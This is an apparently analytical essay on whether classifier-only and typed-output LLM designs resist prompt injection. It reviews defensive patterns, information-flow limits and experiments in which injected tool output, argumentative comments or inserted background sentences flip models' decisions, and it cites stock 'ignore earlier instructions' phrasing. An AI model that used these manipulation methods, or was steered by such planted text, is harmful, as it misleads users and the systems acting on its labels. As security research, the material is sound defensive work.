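# Does restricting language models to classification and routing resist manipulation?

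## What a classifier-only design is and what it is meant to prevent

In a classifier-only design, a large language model reads a message and returns only a label, a route or a few extracted fields. Ordinary code does everything else, such as looking up records, moving money and sending replies. Companies build customer support, ticket sorting and document processing this way. Some choose the design because it is fast and easy to test, and others choose it for security, reasoning that nobody can trick a model into issuing a harmful command if it cannot issue commands.

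That reasoning applies fully to some harms and barely to others, depending mostly on what the code does with each label and who wrote the text the model reads.

### From a message to an action

Suppose a bank runs a support assistant of this kind. Its developers give the model five intents, which are labels for what a message asks for, and two slots, payee and amount, which the model fills with details from the message.

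| Intent | Slots | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | none | Shows the balance of the logged-in customer |
| Address change | none | Opens the address form for the customer to fill in |
| Refund | payee, amount | Pays the amount to the payee, if the checks pass |
| Account closure | none | Begins closing the account |
| Hand to a person | none | Puts the conversation in a staff queue |

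A logged-in customer writes that a shop charged her twice and asks for the 40 pounds back in her current account. The model receives her message, the developers' instructions and the list of intents. It returns only the intent "refund", her current account as payee and 40 as the amount.

The downstream code, meaning the ordinary program that acts on the label and the values, checks that "refund" is on the list, that the amount is a number and that the payee looks like an account. A careful bank also checks that its records show two such payments by this customer and that 40 pounds is under the limit for automatic refunds. If every check passes, the code pays the refund and sends a reply that a member of staff wrote in advance, with the amount filled in. Otherwise, the conversation goes to a person.

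Some models return probabilities along with the label. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a software help desk that an app crashes on startup. The model acts as a router, a component that picks a destination, and must choose between the billing, technical and delivery teams. It returns "technical", with probabilities of 0.03 for billing, 0.95 for technical and 0.02 for delivery. The code can act on a label with a probability of 0.95 and hold one with a probability of 0.55 for review.

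An agent, as the AI industry now usually uses the term, works differently. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical pattern, in which the model turns a request into a plan and carries it out by calling tools. Usually it also reads what each tool returns before deciding what to do next. If the bank's assistant had a database tool, an email tool and a payments tool, it would choose which to call, in what order and with what arguments, and then write its own reply. The possible outcomes would be whatever the tools permit, rather than a list fixed in advance.

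### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model depart from the task its developer set. The name comes from SQL injection, an attack in which a website visitor types part of a database command into a form and the database runs it. A program can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

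Language models have no equivalent. The developers' instructions, the customer's message and any document the application has fetched all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The developers can mark off the parts, but only the model's training makes it follow the marks. *Enterprise-Grade Security*, a white paper from Rasa, which makes software for building assistants, adds that this makes an attack hard to detect, because free text has no schema to validate it against.

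Researchers have tried to train models to distinguish instructions from data. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) describes two such methods. StruQ puts instructions and data into a structured format and trains the model to keep them apart. SecAlign trains the model to favour responses that follow the legitimate instruction over those that follow an injected one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that defences inside the model give some protection, but class them as heuristics that guarantee nothing. They are pessimistic because adversarial examples in computer vision (inputs altered so that a model misreads them) remain an open problem after more than a decade of research.

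That comparison applies more directly to classifier-only designs than to the agents they had in mind. A typical image classifier can only return a label from a fixed list, yet attackers can still fool it. *Input threats*, part of a security catalogue from the nonprofit OWASP, distinguishes evasion, which tricks a model into a wrong decision, from prompt injection, which manipulates a generative system. A language model that picks labels is open to both, since an attacker can try to instruct it or mislead it.

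*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post by the programmer Willison (2025) reviewing the paper of the same name, suggests assuming that anyone who gets malicious text into the prompt has complete control over what the model does next, including its tool calls. Under this pessimistic assumption, an attacker would control a database tool, an email tool and a payments tool if the bank's assistant were an agent, but only one choice among five and the contents of two slots if it were classifier-only.

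A classifier-only design greatly limits what an attacker can do. The harms that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list for a customer-service chatbot include replies with a link that carries private data to the attacker, and "screenshot attacks", in which a user gets the chatbot to produce something embarrassing and posts it online. Neither is possible when staff wrote every reply and the code fills in only checked figures. But an attacker may still influence which of the five options the model chooses and what it puts in the two slots, and the options include giving a refund and closing an account.

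### Who proposes these designs, and on what grounds

The academic version is the "action-selector pattern" of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. They liken the model to a switch statement, which sends a program down one of several fixed branches. Their guiding principle is that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They call agents built on this pattern immune to prompt injection.

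The paper's use of the word "immune" depends on two conditions. The first is that the results of actions never go back to the model. In the paper's example of an assistant for a computer's files, the design is safe because the model never looks at the files. A bank's assistant that reads an attached invoice to fill in the payee doesn't meet this condition. The second is that every action on the list is safe to execute, even when the model chooses the wrong one. The paper's sample chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or point the customer to the settings for passwords or payment details, so a wrong choice wastes only a few seconds. The paper also describes a stricter variant that matches requests against an approved list. It says an attacker might still manipulate the matching, but that everything on the list is presumably safe to execute. That is true of "balance" but not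 of "account closure", and restricting the model's output can't make closing an account safe.

Rasa's CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models) is a well-documented commercial example. A language model interprets each message in the context of the conversation and produces a set of commands, such as starting, stopping or resuming a "flow". A flow is a business process that developers have broken into fixed steps, and a separate dialogue manager runs it. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024), the research paper behind CALM, describes the commands as a small special-purpose language into which the model translates the conversation. The commands can express more than a single label could, but developers still define what can happen. CALM also has optional parts that go beyond the classifier-only design. One lets a model rephrase the prepared replies, and another answers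 questions from a collection of documents.

Rasa's advice on permissions shows the division of labour. Suppose only premium customers may talk to a live agent. Rasa's *Thinking CALMly* recommends enforcing this rule with a "flow guard", a condition in code that removes the option before the model sees it, rather than writing the rule into the description the model reads and trusting the model to apply it. Customers without premium status can't bring the option back by rewording their message, because the model can't select it.

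In *Going Beyond the LLM Hype*, Nichol (2024) objected that agents work out their business logic afresh in every conversation, and promised that Rasa's CALM comes with a "guarantee" that users cannot override its business logic through prompt injection. The Rasa white paper makes the broader claim that even adversarial inputs cannot "trigger unintended behavior". Nichol's promise is defensible if "business logic" means the steps inside a flow. The white paper's claim is much harder to defend, because running the wrong flow is also unintended behavior, even if every step in it runs correctly.

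TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco startup, builds the restriction into the model. Its typed decision model, Jev, released in September 2026, generates no text and returns only a probability, an option or a score. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* advises developers to ask narrow questions and combine the answers in their own code. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile on a conference site, describes a refund system similar to the bank's, in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and the application checks eligibility and applies the limit.

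*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) mostly advertises the product's speed (70 to 500 milliseconds a response, against 3 seconds or more for leading chat models), low prices and probabilities that match how often the answers are right. Security is only a small part of the pitch. Almeida, the startup's founder, calls the product's uses "smart if-statements" and argues that the surrounding code constrains the model. OpenAI now also has a Decisions API, which returns typed answers for classification, routing and prioritization (*DICE*, 2026).

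### Three claims in one

When someone calls a classifier-only system safe from manipulation, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the system can take **no undeclared action**. The bank's assistant cannot raise a credit limit or email a statement to a stranger, because no branch of the code does either. This holds however badly the model behaves, provided the code rejects anything that is not on the list of declared actions. It is the only one of the three that a developer can establish without testing the model. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that Jev and similar models have a type-error rate of 0% because of how they construct their output, so the rate does not measure the quality of their decisions.

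Or they may mean that the system takes **the right declared action**. The fixed list does not ensure this. If a customer asks for her balance and text in the input moves the model to "account closure", every format check passes and the code starts closing the account. A label flip is a change of label caused by an attacker's text, and a hijack is a flip to the label the attacker wanted. Wu and Lim note that the interface restricts the model to declared actions, but an available action can still conflict with the user's task.

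The system can take the wrong action even without an attacker. The Rasa white paper that rules out unintended behavior also describes a caller who wants to delay a payment, "not cancel" it. The speech transcription turns "not" into "and", and in a flow-based system that one word can decide whether the system reschedules the payment or closes it, both of which are approved paths.

Finally, they may mean that the system acts on **true values**. A model can return the right label with false details, such as "refund" with an amount of 400 where the shop charged 40, or with a stranger's account as the payee. These values are still valid in form, because the amount is a number and the payee is an account. Slot-value injection is when an attacker's text puts such a false value into a field. Code can catch a false value only if it has something independent to compare it with. A bank can check a claimed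 double charge against its own ledger, but its only source for a new payee on an emailed invoice may be the invoice itself.

Vendors tend to blur these meanings. Almeida writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate, which is true if hallucinating means inventing an answer that wasn't among the options. A customer whose account the bank has closed by mistake would probably also count choosing the wrong option as hallucinating.

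### Who is attacking

Prompt injection can come from the user, which security writers often call direct injection, or from someone else whose text the system reads, which they call indirect injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues choose not to separate the two in their definitions, but the threat models in their case studies differ sharply on who would gain from an attack.

A hostile user gains nothing from an injection in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' email assistant, because the assistant has only the access that the user already has. Much the same is true of the bank. A customer who wants to close her own account can just ask, so manipulation helps her only where the bank would otherwise refuse, such as when she wants a refund she isn't owed or a look at another customer's balance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a user who tries to return someone else's order through a furniture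 retailer's chatbot. Their remedy is in the code, which can demand credentials or lock the session to one customer's data. With checks like these, the model's label hardly matters. It starts to matter when the code treats the model's output as proof. For instance, if the bank pays any small refund whenever the model reports a double charge, customers have a reason to deceive the model.

Unlike a hostile user, a third-party attacker never logs in. They write text that the assistant will read on a customer's behalf, such as an invoice or the reference line of a payment. A successful injection gives them the customer's authority. Labels that are worthless to a hostile user become valuable to this attacker, because a stranger has no legitimate way to close the customer's account or send her refund elsewhere. Wu and Lim test this kind of attacker, who can edit one designated piece of content in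 the latest tool result but cannot change the user's request or the list of actions.

Changing a classifier's answer sometimes gains even a third party nothing. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a model reads files one at a time and answers only whether each is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a false "yes", but the attacker could get the same result by supplying a real invoice.

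Defences that work against one attacker can be useless against the other. A login check stops a user from reaching into another customer's account, and does nothing about a poisoned invoice, since the customer who forwards it is exactly who she claims to be. Asking the customer to confirm a payment works the other way round: an honest customer may notice the wrong payee, while a dishonest one will happily confirm. (Even the honest one may not look. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.)

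The two attackers can also be hard to tell apart. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user may copy malicious text from an attacker's website and paste it into the prompt without realising. A system that treats attachments as untrusted but customers' typed messages as trusted will then treat the pasted text as the customer's own.

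## What a fixed set of outputs guarantees

Even an attacker with complete control of the model can only choose among the outputs the model is allowed to return. Several research groups have built designs on this idea. It holds up well, but it doesn't guarantee that the model picks the right output.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues claim that their action-selector pattern is immune to manipulation because the results of actions never go back to the model. If an agent reads what its tools return, a sentence planted in an email can steer every later step. An action selector stops once it has picked an action, so it never reads the email.

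The user's own request still reaches the model and may be hostile. For this case, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add context minimisation, which deletes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed. In their example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and slips in an instruction to grant a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the system deletes the customer's message before a model writes the reply. The customer can still influence the query. In the paper's medical chatbot example, deleting the patient's message isn't enough, because an injection can survive in the model's summary of the symptoms and affect how the model words the diagnosis. A stronger version also deletes that summary from the model's input before the model presents the diagnosis, but the patient can still distort the summary that the doctor sees.

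Many useful tasks require a model to read text from third parties, which an action selector can't do. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, connects them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the controller stores the summary under a placeholder name and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model can then have the summary displayed without reading it.

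Willison makes one exception that matters for classifier-only designs. If the quarantined model is sorting text into a fixed set of categories, it may pass its answer straight to the privileged model, because the controller can validate the answer first. But the controller can check only that the answer is one of the allowed categories, not that the text belongs in it.

The map-reduce pattern applies the same separation to a pile of documents. A separate copy of the quarantined model reads each document and returns a restricted answer (the "map" step), and the system then combines the answers (the "reduce" step). Ordinary code can combine them using a rule that tolerates a few corrupted answers, or a second model can combine them after code has checked that each answer is, say, a number. Because no copy reads more than one document, a poisoned file can't change how the system processes the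 others.

The invoice example follows this pattern, since a false "yes" gains an attacker no more than a real invoice would. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe other cases that are harder to dismiss. They concede that an assistant that sorts files may move or copy a malicious one to the wrong place, and that an applicant can trick a résumé screener into reporting many years of experience or ranking them higher. They compare this to sending a particularly good-looking résumé. The comparison seems too generous, because a visible lie can embarrass an applicant at interview, while an instruction hidden in white text, which the paper mentions, raises the score without adding a lie to the visible résumé.

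A short list of outputs can also be too coarse for the task. In one of the paper's designs for a furniture shop's chatbot, a classifier answers yes or no to whether each message is about furniture. If a customer puts a furniture question and an unrelated one in the same message, a single answer has to cover both. The paper recommends combining design patterns, since no single one is likely to suffice against every kind of attacker.

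### Type-directed privilege separation

Placeholders protect the privileged model by hiding the untrusted text from it, so they don't work for tasks where the next step depends on that text's content. For example, an agent can't fix a reported bug without information from the bug report. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) widened Willison's exception to cover such tasks.

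The developer first defines a "handoff", a set of fields that each hold an integer, a decimal number, a true-or-false value or an item from a list that the developer has vetted. The quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and fills in the fields. The model provider's structured-output feature enforces the format, typically by blocking any token that would break it. The privileged agent then reads the handoff and decides what to do. Free text can still be passed as a placeholder that the privileged agent can't open. The privileged agent can send any information to the quarantined agent, because the quarantined agent has no power to act on it.

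The security argument is that an instruction needs free text. A number can't contain words, and the developer wrote any words that appear in a list item. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of arrays to prevent "decoding attacks", in which a long sequence of permitted values encodes a message.

They built three agents, each with and without the defence:

- The shopping agent worked in a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The attacker added an injection to one review of the product that the agent was supposed to buy, hoping to make it buy something else. In the defended version, the quarantined agent gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent saw only the two medians and the number of reviews.
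- The calendar agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The other party tried to extract private details from the user's calendar. The defended agent learned only which time slots the other party had suggested, from a fixed set.
- The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real bug reports, to which the attacker had added a request to create an unrelated file. The handoff gave the type of bug, the likely scope of the fix and a list of suspect passages, identified by file number and line number. A planner that never saw the report wrote three repair plans, and a judge that did see it returned only the number of the best one.

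| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, while the bug fixer lost about a third of its successful repairs. Jacob and colleagues attribute the bug fixer's loss to the natural-language detail in bug reports, which the handoff can't carry. They also needed a lot of testing to find a set of fields that worked at all.

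The zeros are real, but they cover only prompt injection, which Jacob and colleagues define as input that makes a model depart from its task. Their threat model excludes incorrect or bogus input. A review that falsely calls a good toaster a fire hazard, for example, contains no instruction. A quarantined agent that gives it a support score of 0 has done its job properly, but the score is still misleading. The paper acknowledges among its limitations that an adversary could get the quarantined agent to produce a handoff that misleads the privileged one.

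The study's success counts miss another kind of error. In the shopping test, an attack counted as successful only if the agent opened the right product's page and then chose something else in at least three of five runs. The attacker controlled one review per product, and a median barely moves when one score changes, so the injected review could have received a false score every time without affecting the result. But a seller who can plant more than half of the reviews controls the median too. Similarly, the bug-fixing test counted only attacks that created the unrelated file, so a report that sent the agent to the wrong part of the code would not have counted.

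### How much information a label can carry

Information theory gives the design argument a number. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a model must return one of *k* labels, its answer carries at most log₂ *k* bits about the text it read. The proof is short. Call the attacker's text X and the label O, and write H for uncertainty, measured in bits. The information that O carries about X is the uncertainty about O minus whatever uncertainty remains once X is known:

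I(X; O) = H(O) − H(O | X) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂ *k*

The first inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty can't be negative. The second holds because uncertainty about *k* possible outcomes is greatest when all of them are equally likely.

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves an equivalent limit on how much secret information can leak through a program's output. The leak reaches that limit when the input fully determines the output and every output is equally likely. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* defines contamination as the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs. Its formula is the one for leakage, with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted" in place of "public", so the same limit applies to an attacker's influence over a label, regardless of the model or how good the attack is.

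With 8 labels, the ceiling is 3 bits. A 40-character text field that accepts 64 different symbols has a ceiling of 240 bits, because each character carries 6. The bank's five intents carry about 2.3 bits, but the slots add many more. A British account has a six-digit sort code and an eight-digit account number, so a payee slot that accepts any such combination of digits carries about 46.5 bits. An amount of up to 10,000 pounds, counted in pence, carries about 20 more, so nearly all of the capacity available to an attacker is in the slots. If the bank accepts only the customer's own three accounts as payees, the payee slot drops to 1.6 bits.

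The count should cover only the outcomes the code treats differently, rather than everything the model returns. A help-desk router may return three probabilities, one for each team, to many decimal places. If the code sends the ticket to the top-ranked team, or to a person when the top probability is too low, there are only four outcomes, or 2 bits.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues built this measure into FIDES, a system that tags each piece of data with its source, secrecy and type. FIDES ranks types by capacity, with true-or-false values at the bottom, fixed lists above them and free text at the top. A developer can write a policy that lets an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a consequential action, because it carries only 1 bit, while blocking free text from the same source. Costa and colleagues call these permissions "escape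 hatches". The name is fair because the answer is no more trustworthy than before, and the developer has decided to accept the risk. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, but some attacks succeeded when the policy checks were switched off.

Restricting an output to a data type doesn't always limit how much information it can carry. An integer with no upper limit can carry as much as a page of text, so a design that passes one to the privileged model relies on that model not interpreting it as text. The shopping agent's scores avoid this problem because a whole number from 0 to 10 carries less than 3.5 bits.

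#### Repeated calls and long lists

The ceiling applies to each call, so the total grows with the number of calls. Eighty calls with 8 labels can carry 240 bits, as much as the 40-character field. The items in a list returned by a single call add up in the same way, which is why the cap on array length matters. The calendar agent's weekly timetable has about 60 slots, so each suggested time can carry about 6 bits and an ordered list of ten can carry about 60.

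Adding up the bits from each look at an untrusted value can overstate the total. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, someone examines a fixed untrusted value twice, first its last bit and then its last two. The looks yield 1 bit and 2 bits, but the total is 2 because the second look repeats the bit from the first. Asking several overlapping questions about one invoice is similar. An attacker who sends a new invoice each time avoids this overlap and can come much closer to the full sum.

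Whether the answers matter in combination depends on what happens to them. Eighty routing decisions on unrelated tickets don't form a message if the code acts on each one and then discards it, but they might if the code logs them and a model with tools later reads the log.

Repeated calls can also leak secrets. If the model's input contains private data and an outsider can see which branch the code takes, each call can reveal up to log₂ *k* bits of that data. Costa and colleagues prove a formal guarantee for data that the system passes along directly, but it doesn't cover what an observer infers from the agent's choice of actions. In a design that returns only labels, that choice is the main way data can still leak.

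#### What happens as the limit loosens

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as one of setting an information budget. Its Explore Agent reads everything but can't act. Its Safe Agent can act but never sees the untrusted text, only short written hints from the Explore Agent. The tests used GPT-5.2 on 232 bug reports containing injections. An undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, and 97.0% of the attacks on it succeeded. A strict two-model design, with no communication from the quarantined side, stopped every attack but fixed no bugs. With hints of up to 100 characters, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and no attacks succeeded.

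That last figure rose from zero to 4.7% (11 of the 232 reports) under an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each, and the attack failed every time. They suggest that the original successes were due to chance, though they accept that any success counts as a security failure. When they varied the budget between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints made the agent more useful and the attacks more successful.

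The authors offer no formal guarantee, and their design can't provide the kind that a fixed list does. A hint of 100 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet carries up to 600 bits, and the attacker may be able to choose the words. The design relies on a detector that screens the hints, and on short injections rarely overcoming the strongest models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar assumption about short text when they suggest that a coding agent could safely read method names of up to 30 characters from untrusted documentation. In a review of their paper, Willison doubted that this was safe, because a creative attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name that long. A classifier-only design with a free-text slot relies on the same assumption if any model reads the slot later.

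### Which of the three claims follows

The argument establishes the first claim, that the system takes no undeclared action, for any model and any attack, provided the code checks each answer against the list and free text extracted by the model never reaches a component that could treat it as an instruction. The second condition is easy to violate by accident. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email drafted by a quarantined model can carry a new injection to the user's coworkers, even though the privileged model never read the email.

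The argument doesn't address the second claim, that the system takes the right declared action. A correct choice among 8 labels carries at most 3 bits, and the attacker can also send up to 3 bits, so the limit never rules out replacing the right answer entirely. Clarkson and Schneider measure the loss of information about the correct output separately from contamination and call it suppression. In one of their examples, a program takes a trusted bit and an attacker's bit, and outputs the trusted bit unchanged if the attacker's bit is 0 and reversed if it is 1. When both inputs are random, the output bit contains 1 bit of contamination and has lost 1 bit of correct information. Shortening the list of labels limits contamination but doesn't prevent the loss of the correct answer, and only experiments can measure how often a real model loses it under attack.

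The third claim is that the system acts on true values. A type can exclude some false values, since a refund amount can't be a sentence and a score can't be 11, but the values that remain are no more likely to be true than before. *APPA* (2026), a system that tracks untrusted data through an agent's work, separates these two properties. Checking data against a schema gives it "channel and shape confinement", while "semantic integrity", meaning that the content itself is sound, requires a separate sanitizer. The bank can therefore prove that no invoice will make its assistant raise a credit limit, but that proof doesn't establish whether the invoice names the right payee.

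## Experiments on models that can only return a decision

Typed decision models such as TypeSafe AI's Jev are best suited to measuring how often an attacker can change a model's answer, because they return nothing else. If restricting the output were enough to make a model pick the right option under attack, attacks on these models would fail.

A request to Jev contains a "state", which is the text or data to judge, and one or more typed questions about it. AI Engineer describes the three main types. A Noul question asks for the probability that a statement is true, a Choice question asks for one of the options the developer has named, and a Score question asks for a rating of the state against a rubric of ordered levels. The bank could use all three on one message to ask whether the customer is reporting a double charge, which of the five intents fits, and how urgent the matter is on a scale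 from 0 to 4. Jev answers each question independently, even when several arrive in the same request.

A Score answer is an average in which each level *k* counts in proportion to its probability:

score = Σ *k* · p(*k*)

If Jev gives levels 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 1.5, and a small change in the probabilities determines which level is nearer. Choice and Score answers also include a confidence value that summarises how concentrated the probabilities are. Even if Jev's probabilities match how often its answers are right on ordinary inputs, as TypeSafe AI intends, the model can still fail on text written to mislead it.

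Within weeks, other developers released open-weight models with the same kind of interface but very different internals. Kev adds a decision component to Qwen, a family of open language models, and comes in three sizes. Von has only 395 million parameters. OpenSourceJev uses an unmodified small Qwen model to score the options. Strands-decider comes from an Amazon Web Services project for building agents. Testing these models alongside Jev helps show whether a weakness is specific to one product or common to the whole type. The four main studies below all tested Jev 1.13.0, and TypeSafe AI has since released version 1.14.

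### Instructions planted in a tool's output

Wu and Lim took their attacks from InjecAgent, a public set of prompt injection tests for agents that use tools. It pairs 30 attacker goals with 17 user requests to make 510 cases, and they rebuilt each case as a single decision. Jev received the user's request, the name of the tool the agent had already called and that tool's output, including the attacker's text. It chose between giving the final answer, calling the same tool again and calling the tool the attacker wanted. Without the attacker's text, it made a safe choice in all 510 cases.

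The attacks shifted Jev's probabilities more than its choices. On average, the attacker's tool gained 0.043 in probability and the safe action lost about 0.084, but Jev selected the attacker's tool in only 9 cases, or 1.8%. When Wu and Lim offered eight tools instead of three, Jev selected it in 1.6% of cases.

InjecAgent also has an "enhanced" version of each attack, which opens with stock commands to disregard earlier instructions. These commands make the attacks stronger against some agents that generate text, but they reduced the success rate against Jev to zero. In a follow-up test, the "ignore" phrase alone lowered the probability of the attacker's tool by 0.032 compared with a plain request.

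Wu and Lim then let the attacker see Jev's probabilities and try 24 further variations of each attack, keeping the one that scored best. The mean probability Jev gave the attacker's tool roughly doubled, from 0.043 to 0.084. Because Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, Wu and Lim sent each final version five more times and counted a success only if Jev chose the attacker's tool at least three times. Successes rose from 9 cases to 18, or 3.5% of the total. After the search, Jev chose the attacker's tool with a confidence of 0.7 or more in only one case.

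#### Margin and the attacker's share of the text

The margin is the gap in probability between the correct label and the attacker's label. If the bank's model gives "balance" 0.95 and "account closure" 0.02, the margin is 0.93, and an attacker has to move a lot of probability to change the label. If the two stand at 0.50 and 0.45, a nudge is enough. It also seems to matter how much of the text the attacker wrote, since an instruction buried in a long document has more to compete with than one that fills nearly the whole input. Wu and Lim sorted their final results by both factors:

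| Margin before the search | Attacker's text inside a larger result | Result mostly attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 succeeded |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 succeeded | 4 of 29 succeeded |

The 1 in 468 figure is probably the most encouraging result in this research, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Wu and Lim measured the margin with the original injection already in place, when half of the 18 attacks that eventually succeeded had already done so. When the attacker's tool is ahead, the margin is negative, so the case automatically falls in the top row.

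The successes are also clustered. All 13 in the middle column had the same attacker goal, dispatching emergency help. All five in the right-hand column came from the same user request. That column has 30 cases, exactly as many as one user request contributes, so the apparent effect of the attacker's share may come from a single request. Because of this clustering, the 95% confidence interval around the 3.5% runs from 0 to 10%.

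The emergency goal suggests that these models may be influenced by the reasons a message implies for acting on it. A request for emergency help implies that somebody needs it, which is a reason to send it, while a request for a bank transfer implies no such need. Wu and Lim didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results of the other studies.

Some features of the design probably kept the success rate low. It paired every attacker goal with every user request, so the attacker's tool was usually unrelated to what the user wanted. The search varied the packaging around a fixed request, without using a language model to write new text. But the design also overstates the danger, because selecting a tool isn't the same as completing a harmful action, and some of the tools would have needed earlier steps to work. Wu and Lim didn't put the same decisions to models that generate text, so their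 results can't settle whether Jev's restricted output made the attacks fail.

### Comments that argue without adding facts

An attacker doesn't have to give a model instructions to manipulate its decision. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) let an attacker add up to ten short comments, each labelled as external, below the record that the model had to judge. The attacker could not change the record, the question or the labels. The comments could not tell the model which answer to give, claim any authority or state a new fact about the case. They could only argue about what the existing facts meant or how the question applied to them. A language model wrote the comments, guided by the probabilities that the target model returned.

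Wang and colleagues used 100 items from each of three benchmarks, one for each question type. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. MuSR requires a judgment about a long story, such as which character suits which job. SST-5 involves rating how positive a review is, on five levels. The researchers attacked only decisions that Jev got right on the original record. They counted a flip only when the answer passed a boundary by at least a tenth of the scale, to exclude small shifts around it.

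| Benchmark | Question type | Correct decisions attacked | Flipped | Flipped and passed a second check for new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Noul | 91 | 22.0% | 17.6% |
| MuSR | Choice | 67 | 65.7% | 59.7% |
| SST-5 | Score | 58 | 19.0% | 15.5% |
| All | | 216 | 34.7% | 30.1% |

The flip rate averages 34.7%, but it differs threefold between the long stories and the other two tasks. If any crossing of the boundary counts as a flip, the SST-5 rate rises from 19.0% to 43.1% and the overall rate rises to 44.9%. When Wang and colleagues sent the 75 successful inputs to Jev five more times, 72 produced the wrong answer every time.

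Five other models did worse than Jev. On samples of items that both Jev and the other model answered correctly, the same attack flipped 47% of decisions on the largest version of Kev, 48% on the middle one and 62% on the smallest. It flipped 54% on laya, a small model that can't read texts as long as the MuSR stories, and 67% on strands-decider. Jev's rate on the matching items was between 15% and 31%. Strands-decider and the two larger versions of Kev were also weakest on the stories, but the smallest Kev did even worse on the yes-or-no questions.

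These figures probably understate what a capable attacker could do, because the comments came from Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger writer for a subset of the items, the share of attacked decisions that flipped and passed the second check rose from 34% to 58%.

#### Is a changed answer a wrong answer?

A model should change its answer when it is given relevant new information. If a comment on a refund claim says that the shop has already returned the money, switching from "pay" to "refuse" may be right. An attack that changes the answer by adding such a comment therefore shows only that the answer depends on the input.

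Wang and colleagues deal with this by treating the correct decision as a rule applied to facts, D = R(F). The question fixes the rule R, while the record and authorised updates supply the facts F. An outside comment that adds no fact changes neither R nor F, so D stays the same. Any move away from a correct decision must therefore be an error, and nobody has to judge the new answer on its merits. The principle comes from rational choice theory, which requires that equivalent descriptions of a problem lead to the same choice.

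The result is valid only if the comments added no new facts. A separate language model, which was given neither the correct answer nor the attacker's aim, screened each comment before the target saw it. Afterwards, a different model that had played no part in the attack checked all 75 successful attacks and passed 65, which gives the 30.1% in the table. Two people also reviewed 30 randomly chosen successes. They never both found a new fact in the same one, but at least one of them flagged some violation in three of the 30.

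There is good evidence that the comments add no facts, but it is a little less certain that the new answers are wrong, especially on questions that leave room for interpretation. The most effective comments proposed a different reading of the question's own standard, and some readers may feel that this amounts to changing the question. Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and show that the attack still flipped 15 of 58 decisions without that line of argument, compared with 20 with it. However, the two reviewers barely agreed on whether the added text would change the correct decision. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 0.14 after clearer instructions. The flipped decisions are still errors according to the benchmarks' answer keys, but people evidently find it hard to judge whether an added argument justifies a different decision.

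### Background details in the text itself

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker more freedom. The attacker inserted sentences of background or procedural detail into the text under judgment, without labelling them as someone else's. The original words, the question and the options did not change. For each decision, Xu and colleagues targeted the wrong option that the model had rated most likely before the attack, and counted a success only if the model switched to it.

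Across seven sets of tasks, this worked on 312 of the 508 decisions that Jev had got right, or 61.4%. It worked on 64.9% for a plain Qwen model, 72.6% for OpenSourceJev and 73.2% for Von. A single neutral sentence, written without knowledge of the chosen option, redirected only 2.2% of Jev's decisions, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result.

High initial confidence gave only limited protection. The attack succeeded on 45.5% of the 290 decisions where Jev had initially given the right answer a probability of at least 0.9. In most of those successes, at least one version of the text raised the wrong option's probability to 0.7 or higher, so any code that read the probabilities would have treated the mistake as a confident answer.

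The rate on Jev varied by task, from 40.0% in legal reasoning to 85.7% in tool routing. In the tool-routing tasks, Jev read a recorded conversation and picked the next function to call, much as it did for Wu and Lim. The inserted text went into the user's latest message, where a router should normally look to find out what the user wants.

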